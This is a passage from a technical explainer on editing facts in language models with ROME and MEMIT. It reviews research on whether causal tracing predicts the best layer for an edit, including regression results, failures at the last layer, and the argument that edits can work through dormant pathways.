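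Δ = (M₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor is again the gap between the outputs the edit should produce and the current ones. The scale of C₀, which canceled out in ROME, now matters because it sets how much weight the old memories get relative to the new ones. Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ from Wikipedia text as before and multiply it by a constant λ, which they set to 15,000 for GPT-J. Raising λ protected neighboring facts and fluency but made the edits less effective. The combined score was highest at around 10,000.

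In the two-entry example, with the same C, the same new pair and no extra weight on the old keys, MEMIT's formula gives the matrix [[0.6,0.2],[0.4,0.8]]. The edited key (1,0) returns (0.6,0.4), only 40% of the way to (0,1), but the stored key (0,1) returns (0.2,0.8), so it changes less than under ROME. For a single fact, MEMIT's change is always a scaled-down version of ROME's.

Whether an edit fits the new fact exactly, as in ROME, or approximately, as in MEMIT, hardly matters in practice. When Gupta and colleagues made 1,000 separate single edits with each method in one layer, the combined scores were 89.6 for ROME and 89.5 for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and 92.3 for both on GPT-J. They used a later, corrected version of ROME that avoids a form of collapse. Their method EMMET, which solves ROME's exact constraint for a whole batch of facts at once, performed much like MEMIT up to 10,000 facts.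 They attribute this to the key being only an average over random contexts, so fitting it exactly gains little.

### Spreading the change over layers

MEMIT also spreads the weight changes across several MLPs (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). Earlier work on fine-tuning had found that edits are more robust when the weight changes are small. Meng and colleagues reasoned that because every layer adds to the same running total, several small additions can have the same effect as one large one.

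The procedure starts at layer 8, the top of the range. For each fact, gradient descent finds a target for the whole vector at the last subject token after this layer, chosen to make the new answer likely. The difference between the target and the current vector can be at most three quarters as long as the current vector, a limit that replaces the "is a" penalty.

MEMIT then works upward from layer 3. It computes how far the vector after layer 8 is from its target and edits the MLP at layer 3 to contribute one sixth of that difference. This changes the input to every later layer, so MEMIT recomputes the keys before moving on. Layer 4 gets one fifth of the remaining difference, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 gets all that is left. If every layer hit its share exactly, each would supply one sixth of the total, but the least-squares fit is approximate, so later layers may have to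 make up for shortfalls in earlier ones.

The results for 10,000 zsRE facts in GPT-J are below. Efficacy is the share of edited questions for which the requested answer becomes the model's top prediction.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
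| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

After 10,000 successive ROME edits, the model answered fewer of the edited questions correctly than before any editing, and almost none of the unrelated ones. On CounterFact, ROME performed well up to about 10 edits but was declining by the 32nd. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT's combined score was 85.8, though the edited model passed 73.7% of neighborhood tests, down from 83.5% before editing. Fine-tuning scored 67.6 after the same number of edits, but the fluency of the model's text collapsed.

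The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROME, which was not designed for bulk editing. EMMET's results suggest that making the edits one after another caused the damage, since ROME's exact constraint works well when the edits are made together.

Meng and colleagues also tried MEMIT on true facts that the model lacked. They inserted the results of the November 2022 U.S. elections. All the edits succeeded, and 94% carried over to paraphrases. An edit with 289 facts about which constellation a star belongs to raised GPT-J's accuracy on them from 53% to 86%.

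Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that MEMIT edits six layers to fit large batches of facts, not because each fact is spread over six layers. When confined to one layer, MEMIT handled batches of 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, and spreading the change over more layers helped only with larger batches. In Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, one layer handled 256 facts, and spreading the change didn't improve results even for larger batches.

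### Where edits worked best, on average

To check the tracing result, Meng and colleagues ran ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, taking the key from a different token of the prompt each time they changed the token. Edits worked best at the last subject token. There, the middle layers gave the best generalization to paraphrases and the best protection of neighboring subjects, with generalization highest at layer 18. Keys from earlier or later tokens gave poor results on one or the other. Meng and colleagues noted that these results correlated strongly with the causal traces, and took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

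The ROME paper also tested an edit to attention. It trained the attention weights of layer 33, where attention had its largest tracing effect, to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model repeated the new fact when given the original prompt, but when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?" it still described a symbol of France. After the ROME edit, the model described a symbol of Rome. This fits the idea that late attention copies a fact that MLPs have already supplied. But the two edits also used different methods, so the test can't separate the effect of the location from the effect of the editing method.

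In a similar check in the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues tried editing five sets of MLP layers in GPT-J, four from the region with high tracing effects and one from the late layers. Using more layers from the high-effect region gave better edits, and the late set did considerably worse. They took these results as confirming the importance of the causal analysis.

These comparisons are evidence about the token, and they show that middle layers are a good default for ROME and MEMIT. They are weaker evidence about where facts are stored, because they compare one average curve with another. Suppose that three facts have broad tracing curves that peak at layers 14, 18 and 22, and that ROME works best at layer 18 for all of them. The average trace and the average edit success would both peak at layer 18, but choosing the layer from each fact's own trace would give a worse edit for two of the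 three facts. Middle layers could suit every fact for a reason unrelated to storage. For example, the model may not yet have assembled the subject's name at its last token in the lowest layers, and attention may already have copied the information needed by the highest ones.

The best layer also depends on the editor. Before comparing ROME with fine-tuning, Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer to fine-tune, using 50 CounterFact records. They chose layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and layer 21 of GPT-J for plain fine-tuning, and layer 0 of both models for the constrained version. None of these is near the middle layers identified by causal tracing, even though fine-tuning changes the same kind of matrix as ROME. If a fact's location decided where an edit works best, the best layer should not vary this much between methods.

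Hase and colleagues pointed out that measuring edit success only where causal tracing recommends editing does not show whether the same edit would work elsewhere, or whether success rises with the strength of the tracing effect. Meng and colleagues had addressed the first question with their sweep, but only in averages, whereas Hase and colleagues' 2023 study compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They accept that ROME does better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, but note that a regression over individual facts would be stronger evidence even for that result.

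## The 2023 test of whether tracing predicts edit success

Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit at a given layer works better on facts with larger tracing effects at that layer. For nearly every combination of model, editor and measure they tried, it did not. They presented the paper as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### 652 facts at nine layers

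The 652 facts are the ones GPT-J completes correctly among the first 2,000 records of CounterFact, according to the paper's code, Google's *belief-localization*. A completion counts as correct if the true answer is in the first 36 tokens the model generates when it always picks the most likely next token. The code drops the other records because tracing can only locate a fact that the model has learned.

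For each fact, the researchers used ROME to insert CounterFact's false answer at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's default for GPT-J. This gave more than 5,000 fact-layer pairs. For each pair, they recorded the rewrite score, which measures how well the edit worked, and the tracing effect with a five-layer window, which measures how strongly tracing linked the fact to that layer.

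In one record, the edit changes the country of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. Suppose restoring the MLP outputs around layer 9 recovers most of the probability of "Spain" for this university, but hardly any of the probability of the right answer for some other subject. If a fact is easiest to replace where the model stores it, an edit at layer 9 should work better on the university than on the other subject.

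Before the main runs, Hase and colleagues tuned each editor on 100 CounterFact records. The editors could easily have scored higher, but the researchers capped the rewrite score at layer 6 at 99% to limit losses on paraphrases and neighboring subjects. Even with this cap, ROME's edits scored very close to the maximum, which affects how to read the main result.

### Near-zero correlations

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 (p < 0.001), so facts with stronger traces at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. This correlation accounts for only 1.7% of the variation in scores. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The sample of 652 facts was large enough to reveal even a fairly weak relationship, since chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.08 in either direction.

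The sign of the correlation at layer 6 probably means little, since the correlation was −0.006 when Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with the unscaled measures from the ROME paper.

They then fitted three regressions to predict the rewrite score, which put tracing and the choice of layer side by side.

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

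The regression on edit layer treats the layer as a category, so its prediction for every edit at layer 9 is the average rewrite score at layer 9. Its R² is the share of the variation that lies between layer averages. The regression on tracing effect fits one straight line to all the pairs and ignores the layer. The regression on both fits a separate line for each layer, so a relationship that held at only a few layers would still show up.

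Adding the tracing effect to a regression that predicts edit success from the edit layer raises R² by 0.001. The gain is statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but with thousands of data points even a tiny effect can be significant. Hase and colleagues concluded that the tracing effect is essentially unrelated to edit success and that the choice of edit layer matters far more.

### One bad layer

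The edit layer mattered less than the table seems to show. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tried except layer 28, the last. A regression can reach a very high R² when one layer does badly and all the others do equally well.

In an invented example with eight layers, the average rewrite score is 0.98 at seven layers and 0.20 at the eighth. Within each layer, the scores of individual facts have a standard deviation of 0.05.

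- The overall average is (7 × 0.98 + 0.20) / 8 = 0.8825.
- The variance between layers is [7 × (0.0975)² + (0.6825)²] / 8 = 0.0665.
- The variance within layers is (0.05)² = 0.0025.
- R² for the layer is 0.0665 / (0.0665 + 0.0025), or about 0.96.

So the choice of layer accounts for 96% of the variation, even though the seven good layers all work equally well. Without the bad layer, R² would be zero. If the seven good layers ranged evenly from 0.96 to 0.99 instead, the choice of layer would account for about 4% of the variation among them.

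Judging by the published numbers, the real data appear even more lopsided. Hase and colleagues report a root mean squared error (the typical size of a regression's errors) of 0.073 for the regression on layer and 0.315 for the regression on tracing effect. An R² of 0.947 with an error of 0.073 implies a total variance of about 0.10, nearly all of it between layers. Layers whose averages all lie between 0.96 and 1 can contribute at most 0.0004 to that variance. More than 99% of the variance between layers must therefore come from the gap between layer 28 and the rest, so the average score at layer 28 must be close to zero.

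A score near zero at the last layer is expected, because attention in later layers has to carry ROME's change from the subject to the end of the prompt, and no layers come after layer 28. An edit there can barely affect the answer unless the subject is the last thing in the prompt. The R² of 0.947 thus mostly reflects that ROME can't work at the last layer.

This weakens the claim that the choice of layer matters a lot, at least for ROME's rewrite score. It also makes that score a poor test of tracing. When nearly every edit scores between 0.96 and 1, there are only small differences between facts for tracing to predict, and some of those may come from details such as how far gradient descent got in its 20 steps.

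But the same ceiling limits how much tracing could help in practice. The average score at layer 6 is already 0.99, so even a perfect method of choosing a separate layer for each fact could raise it by at most 0.01. ROME users who only want to make the new answer likely gain almost nothing from knowing where a fact is stored.

### Measures with more room

Other outcomes vary more from fact to fact, so they make a fairer test. The table gives R² for ROME on four measures, including an overall score that averages the other three. The last column, calculated from the published figures, divides the gain from adding tracing by the variation that the layer leaves unexplained.

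| Measure | Layer | Tracing effect | Both | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 | about 2% |
| Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 | about 3% |
| Neighborhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 | below 1% |
| Overall | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.629 | about 2% |

The paraphrase score is the most informative because the layer explains only 0.279 of its variation, leaving 0.721 for other factors. The tracing effect adds 0.024, which is 24 times its gain for the rewrite score but only about one thirtieth of that remainder. About 70% of the variation is still unexplained, so the ceiling isn't the only reason tracing predicted so little.

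It is also unclear whether the small gain in R² favors tracing. The regression gives each layer its own line, and a negative slope raises R² as much as a positive one. Hase and colleagues found that ROME's overall score has a somewhat negative relationship with the tracing effect at most layers. The neighborhood score barely varies with tracing and the rewrite score is nearly constant, so the negative relationship probably comes mainly from the paraphrase score. A user who chose layers with strong traces might then get edits that work slightly less well on paraphrases than a user who ignored tracing.

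Excluding the last layer, the choice of layer to edit affects performance on paraphrases more than the rewrite score. Edits carry over to rewordings when made in early layers but not in late ones. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* had already reported this pattern in its sweep over layers of GPT-2 XL, and *But is it really in Rome* draws attention to it. The forum post took it as a sign that factual knowledge is less local than people had hoped.

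Essence drift showed the opposite trend, with edits to later layers generally scoring better than edits to earlier ones. To measure it, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write five short continuations of a prompt such as "Space Needle is a". They then checked how much the edit raised the perplexity of those texts, which measures how badly a model predicts them. Their essence score is 1 if perplexity does not rise and 0 if it rises by 5 or more. Including this score in the average flattened the differences between layers and moved the best ones slightly towards the middle of the model.

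For the same editor and model, the best layer depends on what the user cares about. A trace can't determine which layer is best because it measures recall of the old answer, not paraphrases of the new one or the subject's other properties.

### Five editing problems

The negative result so far is about edits that replace a true answer with a false one. Causal tracing instead restores the true answer after the subject has been corrupted. To test whether edits more similar to tracing would agree better with it, Hase and colleagues defined four new editing problems besides the standard one, which they call error injection.

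| Problem | Input | What the edit tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Ordinary prompt | Raise the probability of the false answer, "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Ordinary prompt | Raise the probability of whatever the model answers when its subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Ordinary prompt | Lower the probability of the true answer, "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Ordinary prompt | Raise the probability of "Spain" further |
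| Fact forcing | Prompt with noise added to the subject | Raise the probability of "Spain" |

Each variant removes a possible reason for the mismatch. Fact erasure is included because knowing where a fact is stored might be more useful for deleting it than for overwriting it. Hase and colleagues tested erasure only on the 489 facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02, since otherwise there would be almost nothing to erase. Fact amplification raises the probability of the known answer, which is often well below 1 even when the model gets it right. Fact forcing is the closest to causal tracing, because it has the same noisy input and the same goal. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that it has little practical use, since there is little need for a model that can recognize a subject such as the Space Needle through random noise.

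They ran each problem with four editors:

- ROME, at one layer.
- MEMIT, spread over five adjacent layers.
- Constrained fine-tuning at one layer.
- The same fine-tuning at five adjacent layers.

Editing five layers matches the five-layer tracing window. If an editor changes all the layers whose outputs the trace restored, its success should be most likely to match the tracing results.

The next table shows what percentage of the variation in rewrite scores the edit layer explains for each combination. The number in brackets is how many percentage points tracing adds.

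| Problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 75.6 (+0.2) | 77.5 (+0.2) | 94.7 (+0.1) | 67.7 (+0.1) |
| Tracing reversal | 6.7 (+0.0) | 75.1 (+0.1) | 29.4 (+1.5) | 21.2 (+0.6) |
| Fact erasure | 64.3 (+0.3) | 69.8 (+0.2) | 85.7 (+0.0) | 92.5 (+0.0) |
| Fact amplification | 38.3 (+1.0) | 42.4 (+1.1) | 88.0 (+0.0) | 90.5 (+0.1) |
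| Fact forcing | 69.7 (+2.7) | 63.4 (+3.2) | 42.2 (+0.3) | 34.5 (+0.9) |

The value for tracing reversal with one-layer fine-tuning is uncertain. Hase and colleagues' table gives 6.7, but a chart in the NeurIPS version of their paper gives 29.4. The gain from tracing is about zero in either case.

Tracing added at most 3.2 points, in fact forcing with five-layer fine-tuning, and no more than 1.5 points outside fact forcing. Editing five layers instead of one did not strengthen the relationship between tracing and edit success. For erasing a fact, where its location might be expected to matter most, the largest gain was 0.3 points.

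A high layer R² leaves little variation for tracing to explain, so these gains could understate its contribution. Dividing each gain by the variation the layer leaves unexplained corrects for this. Tracing then accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation in fact forcing with either kind of fine-tuning, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 within layers, and about 2% or less everywhere else in the table. MEMIT in error injection is a useful case because its scores are less uniform than ROME's. The layer leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, and tracing adds 0.1 points.

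So tracing contains some information about fact forcing. For five-layer fine-tuning, Hase and colleagues found a positive relationship between tracing effects and edit success at many layers, although individual facts were widely scattered around it. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" attributes the relationship between tracing and edit success in fact forcing to the noisy input. Fact amplification has the same target and direction as fact forcing, and error injection, tracing reversal and fact erasure show that changing either one makes little difference, which leaves the noise as the only change that could matter. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. ROME and MEMIT also edited on noisy inputs in fact forcing, and tracing added only 0.3 and 0.9 points for them, so noise alone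 does not produce the relationship. The fine-tuning settings also differed between problems. Fine-tuning ran for 50 steps in fact forcing and 25 in the other problems, and each weight could change ten times as much in fact forcing as in fact amplification. A comparison with identical settings would show more clearly how much of the difference comes from the noise.

### Other data, models and traces

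Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways, mostly with ROME. None of the changes made tracing a good predictor.

With questions from zsRE instead of CounterFact prompts, the layer explained 0.795 of the variation in ROME's rewrite score and the tracing effect explained 0.042. For the overall score, the figures were 0.654 and 0.059. The tracing figures are somewhat higher than on CounterFact, but they are for tracing alone, so they include any variation that the layer also explains. The editing command that Google published for zsRE appears to switch off the filter for correct answers. If the reported runs used that setting, some of the traced "facts" would be ones the model answered incorrectly, which would make zsRE a weaker check than CounterFact.

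**GPT-2 XL.** The second model was GPT-2 XL, in which Meng and colleagues had developed ROME. Hase and colleagues edited it at 14 of its 48 layers and traced with a window of ten, but ran only error injection and fact forcing. In error injection, the layer explained 69.8% of the variation in ROME's rewrite scores, and tracing added 0.1 points. The largest gain was again in fact forcing with fine-tuning, at 2.1 points. This replication is important for the ceiling problem because the layer left about 30% of the variation in ROME's scores unexplained, compared with 5% in GPT-J, and tracing explained hardly any of it.

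Widening the tracing window in GPT-J from five layers to ten, the width Meng and colleagues had used, barely changed the results. The largest change was for MEMIT in tracing reversal, where tracing added 2.1 points instead of 0.6.

Hase and colleagues also measured localization by zeroing, a form of ablation, instead of denoising. They ran the prompt normally but set the MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero in five adjacent layers, and defined the localization effect as the share of the answer's original probability that disappeared. Its correlations with edit success were close to zero across layers for both the rewrite score and the overall score. The failure to predict edit success is therefore not specific to adding noise and restoring clean states. They did not try the swapped subjects that Zhang and Nanda later recommended, which can give different peaks.

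Most facts have broad traces, so nearly any edit layer might hold part of the fact. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the regressions on the 74 facts whose tracing effects are concentrated in a few layers, where location should matter most. For ROME, the layer alone explained 0.927 of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 0.02, and the two together explained 0.929. Across all problems and editors, adding the tracing effect to the layer still improved the fit by at most 3.2 points. With only 74 facts, a correlation within one layer could be as large as about 0.2 by chance, so this check can rule out a strong relationship for concentrated facts but not a modest one.

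These checks make it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one dataset or one tracing method, but they cover a fairly narrow range of models and methods. Besides cautioning about other forms of knowledge, Hase and colleagues note that they tested only two models, neither larger than GPT-J, and that larger models might not follow the same pattern. Their localization methods work on whole layers and their editors change MLP weights, so the result could differ for smaller units, such as single neurons or attention heads, or for editors that change other parts of the model.

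### Choosing a layer for each fact

The results count most directly against editing each fact at the layer where its tracing effect peaks. In GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, a fact's tracing effect at a layer predicts almost nothing about how well an edit there will work, and any fixed middle layer is a better choice than the fact's own peak.

Even if tracing predicted the best layer to edit for a fact, testing the edits directly would be faster. Hase and colleagues report that running one editor on all 652 facts across eight layers took about eight hours on a single graphics card, or about 44 seconds per fact. Saving the traces took about twelve hours, or about 66 seconds per fact.

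*KnowledgeDebugger* raises another difficulty for ROME-style methods, which edit one specific layer. If tracing different wordings of a fact points to different layers, as it did for the Eiffel Tower, the user has no single layer to choose. This objection is separate from the 2023 result because it would apply even if edits did work best at the traced layer.

The regressions have no term for the fact itself, so they mostly compare different facts at the same layer, whereas a user choosing a layer compares different layers for the same fact. If some facts are easy to edit at every layer and also have weak traces at every layer, then weak traces would go with good edits at any given layer. This could hide a tendency for each fact to be easiest to edit at the layer where its trace peaks. A regression with a separate baseline for each fact would show whether this happens. It can hardly matter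 for ROME's rewrite score, where there is only about a hundredth left to gain, but it could matter for paraphrases.

The NeurIPS subtitle contrasts "causality-based localization" with knowledge editing, whereas the subtitle in the code's documentation refers to where knowledge "is stored" and where it "can be injected". The NeurIPS wording is more cautious and more accurate, because the study measured only where two localization methods place facts. The low correlation doesn't by itself show that tracing located the facts correctly and that editing works elsewhere, since tracing may have located them badly. Hase and colleagues lean towards the view that many layers could store a given fact, and they think that tracing and editing answer different questions.

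### Averages and tokens

The findings about individual facts don't overturn the average results that led to ROME and MEMIT. In the 2023 data, layer 6, which ROME's designers chose from averaged traces, had an average rewrite score of 99%, at least as good as any other layer. Its advantage over most other layers was at most three points, so this only weakly supports the traces.

The regressions also suggest that average tracing effects and average edit success agree somewhat across layers. For one-layer fine-tuning in error injection, the tracing effect alone explained 6.2% of the variation in rewrite scores, but it added only 0.2 percentage points to a regression that already included the layer. Nearly all of tracing's small predictive power therefore came from differences between layers, which an average trace could capture without tracing each fact separately.

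Whether average tracing scores match average edit success across layers seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared the two in LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. It averaged tracing scores over the same four-layer windows it edited. In LLaDA, tracing scores and edit success rose and fell together. In Dream, tracing scores dropped after the early-to-middle layers, but edits kept working over a much wider range, as ROME's did in GPT-J. Two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one that disables MLPs, agreed closely with causal tracing in both models, so a bad trace is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch in Dream. The paper's own editing method uses layers and tokens selected by measuring edit results directly.

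The 2023 regressions did not test the choice of token. ROME and MEMIT edit at the last subject token whatever the layer, so the data contain no comparison between tokens. Hase and colleagues repeated the correlations for ROME with the tracing effect at that token in place of the largest effect at any token, and found no positive correlation at any layer. This answers the objection that taking the largest effect had mixed in tokens that ROME does not edit. The repeated analysis does not test whether the last subject token is the right place to edit, and the evidence for that is still the sweep in the ROME paper.

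## Why an edit can work where tracing finds little

ROME can make GPT-J place the Space Needle in a new city by changing layer 21, even if the trace for that fact peaks at layer 5. Some explanations concern what the edit does to the running total, and others how the model recalls facts. They make different predictions about what happens to the old fact and which layers can be edited to produce a new one.

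### Outweighing the old fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that because each layer adds to a running total, a large enough addition at one layer could override what other layers contribute, whether those layers come before or after it. On this view, ROME's change to a single layer outweighs information that the model builds up over five or ten others. They summarize the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

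Suppose five middle layers each add 2 points to a model's score for "Seattle", for a total of 10, and "Paris" has 1 point. The model then prefers "Seattle" by odds of about 8,100 to 1 (e⁹). If an edit at some other layer adds 16 points to "Paris", for a total of 17, the model prefers "Paris" by about 1,100 to 1 (e⁷), although the five layers still add as much for "Seattle" as before. Real contributions don't add up this simply, because attention has to carry them to the end of the prompt and later layers transform them on the way.

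ROME's search for the new value makes this kind of override easy. The method optimizes the vector by gradient descent with all the other layers running normally, so the loss already reflects whatever they contribute to the old answer. A vector that makes "Paris" likely has to be strong enough to outweigh those contributions.

If edits work this way, the old fact should still be in the weights, and some prompts might bring it back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for such prompts in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. After an edit that changes the U.S. president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name, but it may go back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which an edited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model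 returned to its old answer. Without the added text, both editing methods had a success rate of 100%.

| Text before the prompt | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary of the old answer | 55 | 53 |
| The old answer, repeated | 62 | 40 |
| A question that names the old answer | 38 | 37 |

These figures don't estimate how often an ordinary edit fails, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that met their definition of the failure. To find where the old answer came from, they ran the edited model with and without the added text and copied vectors from one run to the other. At the last subject token, the added text weakened the new answer in the early layers, but the old answer still ranked below it. Particular attention heads caused the old answer to overtake the new one in the later layers, at the last token of the prompt.

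We would expect this if the edit overrides the old fact at the subject token while other parts of the model still favor it. Xie and colleagues argue that the attention heads' output matrices encode the old knowledge. But all three kinds of added text contain the old answer, so the heads may partly be copying it from the prompt. A prompt that brought back "Biden" without mentioning him would be better evidence for their claim.

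### Whether any middle layer would do

The ROME paper had already proposed a similar idea. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP could hold a given fact, based on a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that changing the order of a transformer's layers barely affects its behavior.

If the conjecture is right, an edit should work at any middle layer, regardless of where the fact's own trace peaks. The 2023 comparison found this for the rewrite score. The result partly supports the ROME paper, in which Meng and colleagues proposed the conjecture, but it undermines the paper's claim that successful edits at the traced layers confirm where the model stores its facts. If an edit works at every middle layer, success at layer 18 can't show that the fact was stored there.

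The conjecture also doesn't fit all the data. ROME worked in GPT-J at layers 1 and 25, well outside the middle. The layers are also not equally good when the test includes paraphrases, because late edits work poorly on them.

Hase and colleagues raise an objection to their own version of the idea. They cite work showing that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers greatly damages its performance, which is nearly the opposite of the finding Meng and colleagues relied on. Later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones, so it ought to matter where a fact enters the running total. They would therefore be surprised if many layers could hold the same fact, and they leave the question to later work.

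The objection is weaker for a single fact than for a whole layer. Swapping two layers moves everything they do and gives each one inputs it never saw in training. ROME leaves the layers in place, takes the key that the target layer computes, and searches for a value that works with the layers after it. A model could therefore stop working when two of its layers are swapped and still accept one new fact at almost any layer.

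### Restoring a vector and searching for one

Tracing and editing also do different things to the model, and this might be enough to explain the mismatch. An edit changes weights instead of activations, usually to make the model give a false answer.

The aim of an edit explains only a small part of why it can work where tracing finds little. Even in fact forcing, the editing problem closest to tracing, tracing results were only weakly related to edit success for fine-tuning and almost unrelated for ROME.

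The fact that tracing changes activations while editing changes weights also explains little, because a weight edit can reproduce a trace. An edit could take its key for the Space Needle from the noisy run and its value from the MLP's output in the clean run. ROME's formula would then make the layer return, on the noisy input, exactly the vector that a trace of that one MLP restores at the last subject token. Apart from side effects at other tokens, the edit would raise the probability of "Seattle" as much as the trace does, so tracing would predict the success of such edits almost perfectly. But the edits would be nearly useless, because restoring a single MLP output has almost no effect on the answer.

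Editing differs from tracing mostly in that it searches for a new vector. In GPT-J, a vector that produces the new answer exists for nearly every fact at nearly every layer, so knowing how much of the old answer a layer's normal vector contains does little to predict whether an edit there will work.

### A route the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain in more detail how a layer can supply a fact that it doesn't store. They study subspace activation patching, a finer version of tracing in which the researcher replaces only an activation's component along a chosen direction with the component from another prompt, rather than replacing the whole activation. If the model's answer changes accordingly, that doesn't prove the direction encodes the fact.

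For the patch to work, the direction v needs two properties. The two prompts must differ along v, or else the patch changes nothing. And a change along v must be able to affect the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these properties from two unrelated directions:

- a disconnected direction, along which the prompts differ but which has no effect on the output;
- a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same value for both prompts.

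Neither does anything when patched alone. Patching along their sum lets the difference in the disconnected direction switch on the dormant one.

They show this in a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). The output is the sum of these units, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first unit is disconnected because its weight is 0, the second is dormant because its value is 0 for every input, and the third carries the signal. The table shows the effect of patching values from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

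| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined, along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch in the last row changes the output to 5 while the third unit, which normally carries the signal, stays at 1. Someone who saw only the output would think the first two units encode x.

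MLP layers have many disconnected directions, because the second matrix has to discard most of the intermediate result k. In GPT-2 XL, at least 4,800 of the 6,400 dimensions of k have no effect on the rest of the model.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Using sentences in which John gives something to Mary, they ran gradient descent to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. Patching this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's second matrix discards. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference, which suggests that this layer normally plays no part in the task. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream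 reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without its disconnected part.

They got a similar result for facts when they patched from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in". One-dimensional patches changed the model's answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the discarded component. Patching the full MLP activation barely changed the answer.

The link to editing comes from comparing what a patch and a rank-one edit add to the MLP's output. For an intermediate result x, ROME adds

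((C⁻¹k*)ᵀx) × Λ

a number that measures how much x resembles the subject's key, times a fixed vector. Subtracting from x its component along some v, as x − (vᵀx)v, adds

−(vᵀx) × Wv

which has the same form. So for a given ROME edit, one can look for a v that imitates it. The part of v that W does not discard has to make Wv point along Λ, which fixes what the layer writes. The discarded part is free, and Makelov and colleagues choose it so that −vᵀx follows ROME's measure of the subject as closely as possible. (The v here can have any length. An ordinary patch uses a vector of length 1, which turned out to be too weak.)

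In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely matched ROME in its rewrite scores, the direction along which it read the activation, and how much it disturbed the model's outputs. When they removed the discarded part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They also showed that, conversely, any one-dimensional patch of this kind has a rank-one edit that does the same thing at the patched token, with negligible differences in the model's predictions.

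Makelov and colleagues conclude that ROME can work by opening a dormant pathway through an MLP, whether or not that MLP stores the fact. This requires only that the MLP's second matrix can write a useful direction into the residual stream, which it can if it has full rank, and that the intermediate result distinguishes the subject from others, which it will if the vector entering the MLP does. They therefore expect such a pathway in every MLP between two parts of the model that communicate through the residual stream. For facts, that means any layer after the model has assembled the subject's name and before attention has finished copying from it. The GPT-J results fit this well, including the failure at layer 28.

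I find the conclusion more convincing than some of the evidence for it. Much of the conclusion follows from ROME's formula alone, which replaces the layer's old output for the key with the new value, whatever the old output contained. But the close match with subspace interventions begins at layer 20, just above ROME's default of layer 18, and the comparison used only the rewrite score and the overall disturbance. Makelov and colleagues say it would be better to test related facts that ought to change with the edit.

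In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the test that separates real directions from illusory ones. They apply it to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove the part of that direction that the output weights ignore, a patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. The test would therefore classify this genuine direction as an illusion too. They also consider the evidence from the John and Mary task weak, because the patch at layer 8 changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had answered that a few such components acting together would be enough to change it.

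The reply weakens the evidence from the drop below 0.001, since a faithful direction can also lose most of its effect without its discarded part. It does less to weaken the other evidence on facts, which is that patching the whole MLP activation barely changed the answer. That result could still mean that two parts of the layer hold the fact and cancel each other out, which Makelov and colleagues consider possible but unlikely to be common. Whether to call this an illusion matters little for editing, because an edit is supposed to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was in that layer.

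### Recall in stages

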